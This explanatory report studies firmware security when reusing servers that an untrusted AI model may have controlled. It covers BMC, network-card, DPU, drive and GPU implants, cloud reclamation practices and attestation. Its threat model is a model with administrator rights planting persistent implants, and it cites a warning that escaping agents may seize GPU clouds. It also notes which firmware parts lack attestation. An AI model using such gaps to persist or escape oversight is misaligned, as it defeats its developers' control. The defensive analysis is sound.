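The main defence against a false update is a digital signature. The manufacturer computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the firmware image, and signs it with a private key. When a new image arrives, the device computes its hash and uses the matching public key to check it against the signature. If the image has changed, the check fails and the device should refuse the update.

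The signature check only protects the official update route. An intruder who can write directly to the flash chip bypasses it, so the chip also needs write protection. On a well-configured board, the hardware blocks any write to the boot firmware that does not come through the approved update process. The LoJax tool first tested whether the board allowed writes and, if it didn't, tried to exploit a known flaw in older chipsets. ESET therefore recommends newer hardware as well as current firmware.

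A computer can also check its firmware each time it starts. Intel's Boot Guard puts the first step of this check in hardware, outside the flash chip, so that altered firmware cannot approve itself. LoJax and MoonBounce both came from machines without this protection, which was the one most likely to have stopped them. ESET concluded that a machine with Boot Guard properly set up would have refused to start after LoJax altered it. Kaspersky told a reader that the machine with MoonBounce had neither Boot Guard nor a TPM, a security chip that can record what code a computer ran at startup.

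A signature confirms who made a firmware image, but old versions with known vulnerabilities are genuinely signed too, so a device also needs rollback protection to block downgrades. HPE's iLO 5 has a setting for this, but Amnpardaz's representative on the forum warned that it was off by default and that older models lacked it.

The published failures fall into different kinds, and some products had more than one:

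| Product or implant | Protection that failed | How it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Boards that LoJax targeted | Write protection on boot flash | Missing or misconfigured on some, flawed on older chipsets |
| HPE iLO, 2018 | Signature check on updates, and the check at start-up | Flawed |
| HPE iLO 4, after the 2017 patch | Rollback protection | Old signed versions still accepted |
| Supermicro BMCs, 2025 | Signature check on updates | Flawed, and still flawed after two fixes |
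| Supermicro X13SEM-F board, 2025 | Start-up check of everything after the first program; rollback protection | Missing; old signed versions still accepted |
| Some BMCs in Moore's study | Signatures on firmware or saved settings | Missing |

A 2021 talk at Black Hat, a security conference, lists the 2018 flaws in HPE's checks. Supermicro's BMC accepted altered firmware images because of a flaw in how it decided which parts of an image the signature had to cover. The cryptography itself was sound. Supermicro's root of trust feature did not stop the altered images on the board that Binarly examined, because it checked only the first program to run.

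Supermicro's latest firmware blocks both altered images and older versions, but Ivanov points to two remaining weaknesses. The company still signs with the same keys, although new ones would have made every old image invalid. On one board, part of the repaired check runs in the BMC's ordinary operating system. An intruder who already has full control of the BMC might bypass it there, so the check may be useless for removing an existing intruder even though it is good at keeping new ones out.

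Saved settings need the same attention as firmware. Moore describes BMCs that accept an unsigned configuration file, which an intruder can use to run code at every start. The code survives a BMC reset. Because the intruder doesn't have to change the firmware, an operator who compared only the firmware with a known-good copy would miss the code.

Several precautions take little effort if the operator takes them before the model runs. Moore advises operators to disable the internal channel from host to BMC, turn off IPMI (an old remote-management protocol with weaknesses known since 2013), and put each BMC on its own isolated network. Operators can also turn on rollback protection and install current firmware. Chamorro and Weekly, in *Cloudflare’s approach to handling BMC vulnerabilities*, describe a similar policy at Cloudflare, a large network operator. The company limits which programs on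 a host can contact its BMC, keeps management networks unreachable from outside, and logs every firmware change.

Cloudflare also planned to move to OpenBMC, an open-source BMC firmware, partly to get fixes sooner. The move may well be worthwhile, but OpenBMC has serious flaws too. On 15 September 2026, runZero disclosed critical vulnerabilities that let an attacker bypass OpenBMC's login and gain higher privileges (todb, 2026, *Lights Out*).

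### How much the small number of known implants shows

By January 2022, Kaspersky counted three publicly known implants in the flash chips that hold boot firmware: LoJax, MosaicRegressor (which Kaspersky had reported in October 2020) and MoonBounce. iLOBleed, which infects BMCs, would be a fourth. Security researchers had discussed the method for years, so this small number is reasonable evidence that most attackers don't bother with it. Firmware implants are expensive to develop, as Amnpardaz remarked, and attackers can usually get what they need with a stolen password.

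The flaws have not visibly led to widespread implants. MITRE's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* (2025), the public record for one of the Supermicro flaws, includes a CISA assessment that lists no exploitation. Cloudflare checked its BMC logs after learning of flaws in its own servers and found no malicious activity, though an implant that controls a BMC might also control what the BMC logs.

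But the number of known implants depends heavily on who has looked. Investigators found LoJax by following ordinary malware, and they noticed iLOBleed because of an outdated web page on servers whose disks it was destroying. A security product detected MoonBounce while routinely scanning firmware. A quiet implant on a server without such a scanner would probably go unrecorded. If one kind of implant in ten becomes public, four known kinds suggest about forty in all, and if only one in a hundred does, about four hundred. Nobody knows the true fraction. Even four hundred kinds could have infected only a tiny share of the world's servers, since the known attacks were narrowly targeted.

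The implant rate across all servers is the wrong starting point for judging a particular machine. Most servers have never given hostile code administrator rights, but a bare-metal server used to test a model's hacking ability may have. Its risk depends on whether the channel to the BMC was open, which firmware the machine had at the time, and whether its flash was protected. An operator can make a fair estimate if those facts were recorded before the run. Getting them from the BMC afterwards is less reliable because the BMC is the component most in doubt.

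## Firmware in network cards, drives, accelerators and smaller parts

The boot firmware and the BMC are the best-studied places for malware to hide in a server, but an operator who has cleaned both still has to deal with the firmware in network cards, drives, accelerators and smaller parts.

Many of these devices can read and write the server's working memory without involving the main processor, which is called direct memory access (DMA). DMA lets a network card deliver data quickly, but a card with altered firmware might also use it to change a running operating system, even a newly installed one. An IOMMU, a unit that restricts each device to its own area of memory, can block this. *What if you can't trust your network card?*, a 2011 paper by Duflot, Perez and Morin of the French government's cybersecurity agency, points out that an IOMMU might not stop a compromised device from attacking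 other devices, and that it does nothing to protect the data that normally passes through the device.

### Network cards

A network card's firmware moves data between the network cable and the server's memory. On many cards it also handles remote management, so it may keep running when the server is off. Researchers had discussed hiding a rootkit in a network card since at least 2008, but nobody had published a working one, according to a talk announcement from the security conference Recon.

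French researchers gave the first two public demonstrations in 2010, both on Broadcom cards. In *Can you still trust your network card?*, Duflot, Perez and colleagues at France's cybersecurity agency took control of a card over the network. They exploited a flaw in its remote-management function, which required no login if the function was on. From the card, the team could examine every packet and add a backdoor to the operating system's kernel. Vendors issued a patch.

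Guillaume Delugré, a reverse engineer at the security firm Sogeti, started from the host instead, where an untrusted model would be. Delugré worked from public documentation and open-source tools, according to The Register's *Network card rootkit offers extra stealth* (2010). Delugré (2011) explains in *Closer to metal* that software on the host could read and rewrite the card's permanent memory, and that the card did not check where its firmware came from before running it. The stored code had a checksum, which only catches accidental damage. Delugré's experimental rootkit started before the operating system and could use the network while the machine was shut down. It had to share 48 kilobytes of memory with the card's incoming data, and the card had to keep working normally to avoid notice.

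Duflot and colleagues then built NAVIS, a program that lets the operating system monitor a card's processor. It compares the processor's instructions and memory accesses with a profile of the card's normal behaviour, and treats a mismatch as a sign of injected code. The method works only if the operating system is trustworthy and the card's firmware was genuine when monitoring began. An operator with a suspect server can meet the first condition by reinstalling the operating system, but can't assume the second, because the operator is trying to find out whether the firmware is genuine.

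### Signed firmware and data processing units

Modern data-centre cards are harder targets because they usually check the manufacturer's signature before running any firmware. Delugré's approach of writing new code to the card should fail on them. Some also support attestation. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* covers the ConnectX-7, ConnectX-8 and ConnectX-9 network devices and the BlueField-3. An operator can write its own checking software but still depends on NVIDIA for the reference values that define genuine firmware.

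Genuine firmware can also have flaws. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23351* (2026), an entry published on 1 July by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a flaw with a severity score of 9.0 out of 10 in ConnectX and BlueField devices. A hypervisor can give a virtual machine a share of a physical card, called a virtual function, and someone with access to one might be able to run code on the device itself. A model that controlled such a virtual machine might therefore get into hardware that the host and other virtual machines also use, without first defeating the hypervisor.

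The entry describes running code on the device, which is different from surviving a restart. If the card properly checks its firmware at every start, a full reset should remove the intruder, unless the intruder can also bypass that check.

A data processing unit (DPU) is a NIC with general-purpose processors that run a complete operating system. Cloud providers use DPUs to keep their networking and storage software off the processors that customers use. NVIDIA's BlueField-3 DPU also has its own BMC, with a source of attestation separate from the one for the DPU's processors and network functions. Malware could therefore hide in most of the same places in a DPU as in its host server, and reinstalling the server's operating system does not reinstall the DPU's.

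In July 2026 NVIDIA disclosed another flaw scored 9.0, according to Cyber Security News' *NVIDIA BlueField Vulnerability Enables Code Execution Attacks*. The flaw was in the BlueField-3 software that presents virtual network devices to the host. AhnLab's *Security Update Advisory for NVIDIA (Networking Bluefield ConnectX) Products* (2026) dates the patches to 28 July. If a server used these virtual devices while running an untrusted model before that date, its DPU was vulnerable.

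A server's manufacturer may not supply updates for the DPU inside it. Dell's *DSA-2026-121* (2026), an advisory from March, lists corrected firmware for the ConnectX-7 and ConnectX-8 cards in PowerEdge servers. One of the flaws also affects the BlueField-2 and BlueField-3 DPUs, but Dell supplies no updates for those and sends customers to NVIDIA, so an operator who installed every package from Dell would have left the DPUs unpatched.

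### Drives

A drive's firmware runs on its controller, which controls where data is physically stored, retires worn-out areas and carries out every command from the host. Administrators can install the manufacturer's updates from the operating system, so the main barrier to installing altered firmware is whatever signature check the drive performs.

In February 2015 Kaspersky reported that a hacking group it called the Equation Group had modules for rewriting the firmware of hard drives from most major makers, including Seagate, Western Digital, Toshiba and Samsung. The altered firmware could survive formatting and a new operating system, and could keep data in a hidden area of the disk. Kaspersky found very few victims of this method, which suggests that the group saved it for its most valuable targets.

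The case also suggests how hard such implants are to find. The modules Kaspersky had found, which rewrite the firmware, are ordinary files. Its researchers warned that most hard drives have commands to write firmware but none to read it back, so a security program cannot compare the drive's firmware with a clean copy.

A command that clears every block of user data does not erase the drive's firmware, because the controller stores it in a reserved area and cannot work without it. Altered firmware could also skip the erasure and report success, much as iLOBleed faked BMC updates.

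Some newer storage equipment can produce better evidence. HPE documents a way to fetch signed measurements from a storage controller, which manages a group of drives, but those measurements do not necessarily cover the firmware on each drive. An operator also needs reference values for every drive model in use. NVIDIA's *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.1* lists five drive models, from Samsung, Micron and Kioxia, for a single server model.

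But drives are easy to replace. An operator who cannot check a drive can install a new one, which comes with its own firmware. Replacing a chip soldered to the main board is much harder.

### GPUs and other accelerators

Most of a GPU does arithmetic, but it also contains small processors that manage the rest. On NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs, one called the GPU System Processor does much of the work of starting and controlling the chip. The VBIOS, firmware stored in flash memory beside the GPU, prepares the GPU for use when the server starts. *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer's question on NVIDIA's forum, describes how the management processor in Hopper GPUs supplies signed measurements. A verifier then compares them with reference values for the VBIOS and the driver.

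The complaint in that question's title is reasonable. An operator who receives a matching measurement labelled "driver" needs to know which code it covers, and a developer studying the system closely could not tell.

A mismatch can also be hard to interpret. NVIDIA warns that a Hopper GPU may fail attestation after a legitimate repair that permanently switches off a faulty memory channel, because older drivers do not recognise the repair. If a GPU that an untrusted model used fails in this way, the operator should check its repair records, if any were kept, before concluding that someone altered the firmware.

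Secure Boot on an accelerator should stop altered firmware that arrives through software. Petrie and Aarne caution that physical attacks can sometimes defeat it, but those require a person with equipment at the board, which a model running on the server doesn't have. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, are more doubtful about security features built into AI chips. They call some of these features commonplace, but expect that states could get around them until substantial further research is done, and think that insecure chips may need replacing.

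Their concern is whether one country could trust chips in another country's data centres. In that case the opponent owns the hardware, can take it apart and may have influenced its suppliers. A model that got loose on a server for a few days is a much weaker opponent, so these doubts only partly apply to it. Dependence on proprietary designs is a problem in both cases, because it makes it hard for an outsider to confirm that the firmware on a chip does what its maker intended.

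Arm's Mali GPUs, which are common in phones, have their control processor's firmware loaded by the operating system each time the GPU starts, without a signature check. *FAARM* (Hasan, 2025) summarises an attack called MOLE that exploits this. An attacker who controlled the kernel could substitute other firmware, read protected memory at more than 40 megabytes a second and change the results of AI models. Hasan proposes that the chip's most privileged software check the firmware's signature and lock the firmware in memory. The check took 1.34 milliseconds on average in an emulation, but Hasan did not test it on a real GPU.

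Hasan writes that the weakness also affects cloud accelerators but does not demonstrate it on one. MOLE is also a poor guide to AI servers because the Mali firmware comes from a file on the device's main storage. An attacker could do a great deal of harm with this method, but reinstalling the operating system should replace the compromised firmware.

The same is true of two other weaknesses that Guo and Tomlinson describe. A GPU's memory may still hold one customer's data when the next customer starts using it, and researchers have made AI models less accurate by flipping bits in GPU memory. Both problems matter when several users share a GPU, but the memory loses its contents when the power goes off. They also say that the hardware, firmware and drivers of accelerators often lack sufficient monitoring, which is more relevant to implants.

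### Counting the firmware in one server

NVIDIA's DGX B300, a current AI server with eight GPUs, has many pieces of firmware to check. The *DGX B300 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.08.1* lists 21 types of component with firmware, 15 outside the GPU tray and six on it. Many types occur more than once, and a sample inventory in NVIDIA's *Viewing the Installed Firmware and Package Versions* has 70 entries for a single machine.

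Eight of those entries are small stores of data on the GPUs, called InfoROMs, which NVIDIA's remote update cannot rewrite along with the GPU firmware. That leaves 62 updatable parts. The sample omits the data drives, the boot drives, an Intel network chip and the TPM, all of which appear in the update guide. Counting one of each brings the total to at least 66.

The table sorts the 62 parts by whether an operator could get a signed measurement of their firmware. NVIDIA documents attestation for the ConnectX-8 and the BlueField-3. The evidence for the entries marked "likely" is indirect. The B300's GPUs are marked "likely" because they are newer than Hopper GPUs, which support attestation. The other likely parts have an external root of trust, a separate chip that guards one component's firmware. NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View* describes how, in the related GB200 switch, these chips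 attest their own firmware and both stored copies of the component's firmware.

| Part of the DGX B300 | Number in the sample | Signed measurement |
|---|---|---|
| ConnectX-8 network devices | 8 | Documented |
| BlueField-3 DPUs | 2 | Documented |
| GPUs | 8 | Likely |
| Main BMC and boot firmware | 2 | Likely |
| GPU tray's own BMC, FPGA, two NVSwitches and a management NIC | 5 | Likely |
| External root-of-trust chips | 7 | Likely |
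| Power supplies | 12 | No sign of one |
| Parts labelled "SMA" beside the GPUs and network devices | 12 | No sign of one |
| Programmable logic chips (CPLDs) | 4 | No sign of one |
| PCIe switches | 2 | No sign of one |

An operator could therefore probably get signed measurements for 32 of the 62 parts, but there is no sign that it could do so for the other 30. This may be too pessimistic, since a chip can have internal protections that an inventory does not show.

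The 30 parts are not equally dangerous. The 12 power supplies could shut the server down or perhaps damage it, but they don't normally handle its data. They have a lot of firmware for devices that look so simple, with NVIDIA listing three version numbers for each supply.

The two PCIe switches are a greater concern for a defender. PCIe links connect the main processors at high speed to devices such as drives, network cards and GPUs, and a switch passes traffic between them. Altered firmware in a switch would be well placed to interfere with that traffic, although encryption between the devices would limit what it could read.

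A CPLD is a chip whose internal wiring comes from a file that the maker can update. Server boards commonly use CPLDs to control the order in which other parts receive power and come out of reset. A root of trust has to run before the component it guards, so a CPLD that changed the order might undermine the root of trust. The list of attested components on NVIDIA's GB200 switch leaves out the CPLD. According to NVIDIA's manual for the switch's BMC, the CPLD is also the only component without a meaningful version number.

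Retimers and optical modules are easy to overlook. A retimer cleans up the electrical signal on a long PCIe link, and an optical module turns electrical signals into light for a fibre cable. The guide for the older DGX B200 lists retimer firmware for both the main board and the GPU tray. The B300's table lists neither retimers nor optical modules, but NVIDIA mentions both in that server's known issues. NVIDIA also describes how a switch's operating system can update an optical module's firmware. Technicians can unplug a module and move it to another machine, so a record of one server's firmware may miss a part that was in the server during the run.

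NVIDIA's inventory tool compares only version numbers, which an implant can fake. Its labels can also be misleading. The sample lists two devices as "CX7NIC", which suggests ConnectX-7 cards, but their version numbers belong to the series NVIDIA uses for the BlueField-3, a DPU that runs its own operating system. An operator who relied on the label might not realise that the server contained two DPUs.

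According to NVIDIA's *DGX B300 Firmware Update Guide*, administrators can install updates through the BMC or from the host's operating system. A model with administrator rights on the host could therefore at least try to install firmware on these parts.

New firmware also does not always take effect when the update finishes. The BMC needs its own reset, and the boot firmware, PCIe switches and GPU tray need a system power cycle. The external roots of trust and the CPLDs need every power supply disconnected, either by hand or through a remotely controlled power unit. If an operator reflashed everything but only rebooted, the parts that the other checks depend on would still be running the old code.

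In NVIDIA's larger systems, some firmware runs on parts that the servers in a rack share. NVIDIA lists separate firmware for the power-shelf controllers, power supplies and switches in its GB200 and GB300 racks, with power equipment from two manufacturers. If an operator removes one suspect server for cleaning, the power shelves and switches it was connected to stay in use by the other servers.

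## What bare-metal clouds do when a server changes hands

Cloud companies routinely deal with suspect firmware. A customer who rents a bare-metal server has full control of it for hours or months, then returns it, and the provider rents it to someone else. The work the provider does on the server between customers is called reclamation. The provider usually can't tell whether the first customer was malicious. This is the closest existing case to an AI developer reusing a server that an untrusted model has controlled.

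### The Cloudborne experiment

In February 2019 Eclypsium published a test of whether a change to a server's firmware would survive when the provider reclaimed the server. Eclypsium ran the test on SoftLayer, a hosting company that IBM had bought in 2013 and made part of IBM Cloud. SoftLayer rented out some Supermicro servers that the researchers already knew to be vulnerable. Eclypsium called the weakness Cloudborne.

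The team picked a data centre with only a few servers of one type, which improved its chances of getting the same machine twice. It rented one, confirmed that the BMC had the newest firmware Supermicro offered, and noted the serial numbers. The researchers then installed a copy of that firmware with one bit changed. The bit was in a comment in a text file, so the change did not affect how the BMC worked. They also added an administrator account to the BMC. According to Eclypsium, any customer could have made the firmware change without hacking skills.

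The team returned the server, then rented others from a different account until it got one with the same serial number. The extra BMC account was gone, so SoftLayer had cleaned part of the BMC, but the altered bit was still there.

| On the BMC | After reclamation | IBM's later change |
|---|---|---|
| Extra administrator account | Removed | None needed |
| Altered firmware | Still there | Reflash with factory firmware before every new customer |
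| Logs of the previous customer's activity | Still there | Erase |
| Main administrator password | The same as before | Generate a new one |

The altered firmware differed from the newest version only in that comment, so checking version numbers would not have detected the change. IBM (2019) addressed this in its 25 February advisory, saying it would reflash every BMC, including those that already reported up-to-date firmware.

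Eclypsium sells firmware security, so it had a commercial interest in the result, but IBM accepted its main point. IBM's advisory says that an attacker could overwrite the BMC's firmware, return the server and use the altered BMC against the next customer. Barth's *IBM updates firmware to fix flaw in cloud server's BMC component* reports that IBM rated the problem as low severity. IBM argued that a BMC has too little processing power and memory to make such attacks easy, that each customer's BMCs had their own private network, and that it had seen no sign of exploitation. Eclypsium scored the flaw at 9.3 out of 10, because even a slow BMC can reach the host's memory, files and firmware. The iLOBleed attacks, which destroyed servers' data from a BMC, later supported Eclypsium on this point.

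The fix came nearly six months after Eclypsium first reported the problem in September 2018. Tech Monitor adds that on 26 February, the day after IBM's announcement, Eclypsium said it still had unauthorised access to a server. The fix may still have worked, because IBM promised to reflash BMCs between customers, and a server that Eclypsium was still renting might not have gone through the new process yet.

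IBM's advisory covers only the BMC, not the boot firmware, network cards or drives, and it does not explain how IBM confirms that a reflash has worked. HD Moore had found that another cloud company also failed to detect and reflash altered BMC firmware, according to MacSurfer's *Supermicro hardware weaknesses let researchers backdoor an IBM cloud server*. In ITPro Today's *Bare-Metal Cloud Firmware Security Fail Isn't Limited to IBM*, John Loucaides of Eclypsium said that many smaller providers lacked IBM's resources.

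### Reflash everything, or charge the customer

Reflashing a server between customers is difficult. In December 2020, Miller (2020), in *[ironic] Securing physical hosts in hostile environments* asked other OpenStack users how they returned physical servers to factory settings. Miller had found no proper way to do it. On typical hardware, someone had to move a jumper (a small connector on the main board) and then physically disconnect the power.

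Miller still wanted to reset everything between customers, but frequent rewriting wears out flash chips, so Miller suggested skipping the rewrite when the existing firmware had a valid signature.

Jeremy Stanley described other organisations that planned to check returned servers for tampering but had put off automating the repair, because they expected to need it extremely rarely. Under this policy, which Stanley summed up as "You break it, you buy it", they could restore a tampered server by hand and bill the customer for the work, or charge for the hardware without attempting a repair.

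Charging the customer only works if the provider notices the change, and if the check misses an implant, the next customer gets it. Reflashing everything doesn't depend on noticing, but the provider has to be sure the rewrite happened. Julia Kreger, another participant, said that a number of operators already reflashed devices at each cleaning, using software that ran on the server itself and that they had to tailor to their hardware. Stanley replied that firmware with a backdoor could fake the rewrite, as iLOBleed did.

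Skipping the rewrite when a signature matches has a similar weakness if the device checks its own signature. Miller acknowledged this for drives and added that an attacker might install a version from before the manufacturer introduced signatures.

Nobody in the discussion had a complete answer. Jay Faulkner, who had tried to secure such servers in an earlier job, had relied mainly on extensive testing and good relationships with manufacturers. He thought manufacturers would listen only to customers with real buying power. Miller preferred to reduce what needed cleaning by using a server with no internal drives or extra cards, which would load its firmware from a trusted external source at every start.

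### Bolted

Researchers had already built a system that did part of this. Bolted, which Mosayyebzadeh, Mohan and colleagues (2019), in *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud*, describe, uses no local disks by default. It also lets the customer check a server's firmware instead of trusting the provider to have cleaned it. A server goes through these steps:

1. The customer reserves the server and moves it into an "airlock", a network that connects it to the services doing the check but not to other servers. This keeps an infected server from spreading anything while it waits.
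2. The server starts a small open-source firmware called LinuxBoot, either from its own flash chip or over the network, and loads a program that will report what has run.
3. An attestation service compares hashes of the firmware with a list of approved ones.
4. If the hashes match, the server joins the customer's private network. If they don't, it goes into a pool of rejected machines, cut off from the rest of the cloud.
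5. The customer starts an operating system and applications on the accepted server.

The provider has to run the service that moves servers between networks, because only the provider controls the switches, but the customer can run everything else. The provider's service has about 3,000 lines of code, few enough for a customer to inspect.

The checks took little time. With LinuxBoot in its flash chip, a server was ready in under three minutes without attestation and under four with it, an increase of about 25%. Mosayyebzadeh and colleagues conclude that speed is not a reason to skip attestation. A server with ordinary boot firmware took about seven minutes, including attestation and setting up encryption for its disk and network traffic. Foreman, a common installation tool, took 1.6 times as long with no security checks.

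Part of the speed comes from LinuxBoot, which completed the hardware's start-up tests in 40 seconds, against about four minutes for the standard firmware. The rest comes mostly from keeping the operating system on remote storage. A server typically fetches less than 1% of the system image when it starts, and the provider has no local disk to erase afterwards, a step that can take hours. Set-up times stayed fairly steady for up to eight servers at once but rose sharply at sixteen, partly because the prototype could check only one server at a time.

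Once the servers were running, encryption slowed them far more than attestation did. A calculation that needed little communication between servers took about 18% longer with encryption, and one that needed a lot took about 200% longer. Sorting 260 gigabytes of data took about 30% longer. Mosayyebzadeh and colleagues say that an organisation using its own infrastructure does not need to encrypt its network traffic, but they add that encryption limits what an altered network card or storage controller can read or change. An AI developer worried about those devices may therefore want encryption even on its own network.

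Bolted checks only the firmware that the main processor runs. In 2019, network cards, GPUs and similar devices had no standard way to prove to an outside party what firmware they had. Bolted does not check the BMC either, so it would have accepted the server in Eclypsium's experiment.

### How the largest providers protect firmware

The largest cloud companies have put their own security hardware into their servers, and most use it to keep customers from changing firmware.

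Amazon Web Services (AWS) protects server firmware with Nitro, a set of cards and chips it designs itself. One chip sits on the main board and controls all writes to the memory that holds firmware. AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* explains that this chip prevents the main processors from updating firmware, even when a customer has the whole machine. At start-up, the chip holds the processors and the baseboard management controller (BMC) in reset while a separate card checks the boot firmware, the BMC's firmware and all other system firmware. According to AWS's *Instances built on the Amazon Nitro System*, a bare-metal server can take 20 minutes to become available, partly because of these checks.

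Google's Titan chip sits between a processor and the flash chip that holds its boot firmware. It reads all of that firmware before the processor can run any of it, and checks the signature on each update before allowing the write, as Google's *Titan hardware chip* describes. Google can also revoke firmware versions with known flaws. Google's list of threats includes someone who rents bare-metal servers and searches every device for a way to stay in the machine and attack later customers. To counter this, Google power-cycles the whole machine between bare-metal customers and confirms that its firmware measurements match the expected values.

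Microsoft's equivalent is a chip called Cerberus, which sits between the host and the flash and continuously measures the firmware stored there. Microsoft's *Project Cerberus* explains that the chip uses a list of authorised firmware versions, and that a server must pass attestation before it can join Azure and run customers' work.

Oracle lets its customers change firmware and replaces all of it afterwards. According to Carne in *First principles baking security into the cloud*, Oracle considered blocking changes, but some customers wanted to install firmware versions they had qualified for their own software, or to change settings on network cards and drives. Oracle also decided against relying only on signatures, because the boot firmware that would do much of the checking is complex and has had many flaws.

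Oracle instead puts a root-of-trust card in every server. The card is one of the first parts to start, and customers cannot see or reach it. It erases the BMC's storage and writes clean firmware using electrical signals, without relying on the firmware already there. The clean BMC then rewrites the boot firmware, and the server starts from that. Finally, the network cards, drives and GPUs get new firmware. If any step fails or reports an error, the security team investigates the server, and no customer can use it in the meantime. Oracle's *Secure Compute* says the company does this between all customers, including those who rented only a virtual machine.

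This answers Stanley's objection for the BMC and the boot firmware, since nothing an intruder left there is involved in the rewrite. The evidence is weaker for the other devices. Oracle can force some of them to start from code that nobody can alter, but it updates others with the manufacturers' own tools, and Carne does not say which devices are in which group. If a tool relies on a device's existing firmware to install the update, an implant in that firmware could still fake the update.

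AWS and Google can stop an implant when someone tries to write it or when the server next starts. Oracle depends on the rewrite, which can remove an implant without recognising it. These descriptions all come from the companies, and none includes an outside test like Eclypsium's. The designs also rely on chips or cards built into the providers' servers, so a company that already owns ordinary servers can't easily copy them.

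### Smaller GPU clouds in 2026

AI developers also rent hardware from neoclouds, newer companies that specialise in GPUs. Between April and July 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis tested 32 clusters from 25 providers. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) lists several common faults relevant to reclamation. Some providers had no automated way to reinstall firmware and operating systems, so they passed machines from one customer to the next without setting them up afresh. Some gave customers access to the BMC network or to the management ports of data processing units (DPUs). The analysts don't say how many providers had each fault.

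The DPU fault comes partly from a default setting that lets the host server's administrator install a complete new operating system on NVIDIA's BlueField DPU. In a bare-metal cloud, the administrator is the customer, whom the DPU is supposed to restrict, and reimaging the host doesn't undo the customer's changes to the DPU. In early tests on a handful of providers, Nanos and colleagues found at least one host still connected to its DPU in this way. They recommend switching the DPU to NVIDIA's zero-trust mode, which blocks access from the host, and reflashing and reimaging the DPU between customers.

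Some smaller providers already take such precautions. Lambda says it runs the DPUs in its bare-metal servers in zero-trust mode. CoreWeave, one of the largest neoclouds, has a DPU in every server to keep customers apart, according to SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX 2.0*. The report compares this to AWS's use of Nitro.

Nanos and colleagues mostly tested what a customer could see and reach, and they don't describe changing a server's firmware and renting it again. Their findings show only that an implant could have survived at some providers. They gave each provider 90 days to fix the problems, and each one either confirmed a fix in writing or passed a second check.

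A compromised server could affect an AI company's models as well as leak its data. In October 2026, Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* reported a demonstration with NVIDIA in which compromised infrastructure could affect a model and its reasoning without ordinary security tools detecting it. Eclypsium, too, sells products for this problem, but NVIDIA makes the hardware and had little to gain from exaggerating the risk.

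The intruder at a neocloud may also be an AI agent. *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026) reproduces a warning from the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever that the next agents to escape will try to take over a neocloud to run more copies of themselves. A provider that discovered such a takeover would have to reclaim its servers from an agent with which it had no contract.

### When one company is on both sides

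An AI developer that owns its servers has some advantages over a cloud provider. It knows which model used each server and what access the model had. It can record the firmware beforehand and keep a server in isolation for as long as a check requires. It also has no customers asking to change the firmware, so Oracle's reason for allowing changes doesn't apply. The first planned production use of Bolted was similar in that one party might be both provider and customer, since organisations in a shared data centre would lend one another computers.

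According to Nanos and colleagues, frontier AI companies that rent servers usually take bare-metal clusters and give the provider only read access to its own systems. The developer may then be the only one who knows that an untrusted model had administrator rights on a machine. When the rental ends, the provider will probably put that machine through its normal reclamation process, which may be no better than SoftLayer's was in 2018. The developer should therefore tell the provider what ran there, or agree on a stricter procedure before the run.

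Charging for damage makes no sense when the tenant is a model. Human customers have given the provider a name and a means of payment, and most have no reason to tamper with firmware, so the provider can reasonably expect very little tampering. A developer that has tested a model's hacking ability can't assume that tampering will be so rare.

The model may also be better at compromising hardware than the human customers for whom clouds designed their procedures. It can examine every device in a server without getting tired, so even if a procedure has stopped human customers for years, that is weaker evidence that it would stop the model.

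The risk also depends on who uses the server next. Eclypsium had to rent servers repeatedly to get the same machine back, and a real attacker usually wouldn't have known who would get it next. Inside an AI company, the next job might be another copy of the same model, which could use whatever the first copy left behind, or a job that handles the company's most valuable weights. But a developer, unlike a cloud provider, can choose the next job, so it can assign a server that may be compromised to work that exposes little worth stealing.

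## How attestation checks a machine's firmware, and where it fails

Before reusing a server, a developer wants to know what firmware it is running. The version number the server reports isn't reliable, because an implant can falsify it, as iLOBleed did. Attestation instead records each piece of start-up code before that code runs and can interfere with the record. A protected key then signs the record, and another machine checks it.

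### Measured boot

In measured boot, each stage of start-up computes the hash of the next stage before running it. This hash is the measurement. It goes into a protected register, usually in a TPM, the security chip that records what a computer ran at start-up. Software cannot write a value of its choice to the register. It can only extend the register, which combines the new measurement with the value already there:

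new = H(old || measurement)

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and || joins two values end to end. The register returns to its starting value, normally zero, only when the machine restarts.

For example, a toy hash function might join two two-digit numbers into a four-digit number and keep the remainder after division by 97. Two servers each measure their boot firmware, then the bootloader (the program that loads the operating system), then the kernel. All three are genuine on the first server, but an intruder has altered the bootloader on the second, so that bootloader's measurement is 72 instead of 27.

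| Stage measured | Genuine server | Server with altered bootloader |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 00 | 00 |
| Boot firmware (41) | 0041 gives 41 | 0041 gives 41 |
| Bootloader (27 or 72) | 4127 gives 53 | 4172 gives 01 |
| Kernel (63) | 5363 gives 28 | 0163 gives 66 |

The kernels are identical, but the final values differ because each value depends on everything measured before it. The order matters too, so if the genuine server measured its bootloader before its boot firmware, it would end at 41 instead of 28.

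By the time the altered bootloader runs, its own measurement is already in the register. It can report a false measurement for the kernel, but it cannot undo the 72. With the toy function, it could still hide the change by reporting a kernel measurement of 25, which would bring the register back to 28. With SHA-256, which has 2^256 possible outputs, nobody knows a practical way to find such a measurement.

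The register holds only the final value, so the server also keeps a log of the individual measurements. The checking machine repeats the calculation from the log. If the result matches the register, the log is intact and the checking machine can see which component, if any, changed.

Measured boot does not block any software, so the server with the altered bootloader starts normally. Secure Boot should refuse to run that bootloader, but it accepts any version that has a valid signature and has not been revoked. A measurement identifies the exact version, which is more useful to someone investigating a suspect server.

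Nothing measures the first code to run. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues (2023), in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, give the example of a device whose first code sits in read-only memory, so the checker has to trust the manufacturer's account of that code. They also point out that a TPM relies on other components to supply its measurements. An intruder who controlled the code that takes the first measurement could supply the hashes of genuine firmware while running something else.

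### The remote check

A suspect server cannot judge its own measurements, so a separate machine does it:

1. The checking machine sends the server a nonce, a random number that it has not used before.
2. The server's security chip signs the register values together with the nonce, using a private key that should never leave the chip.
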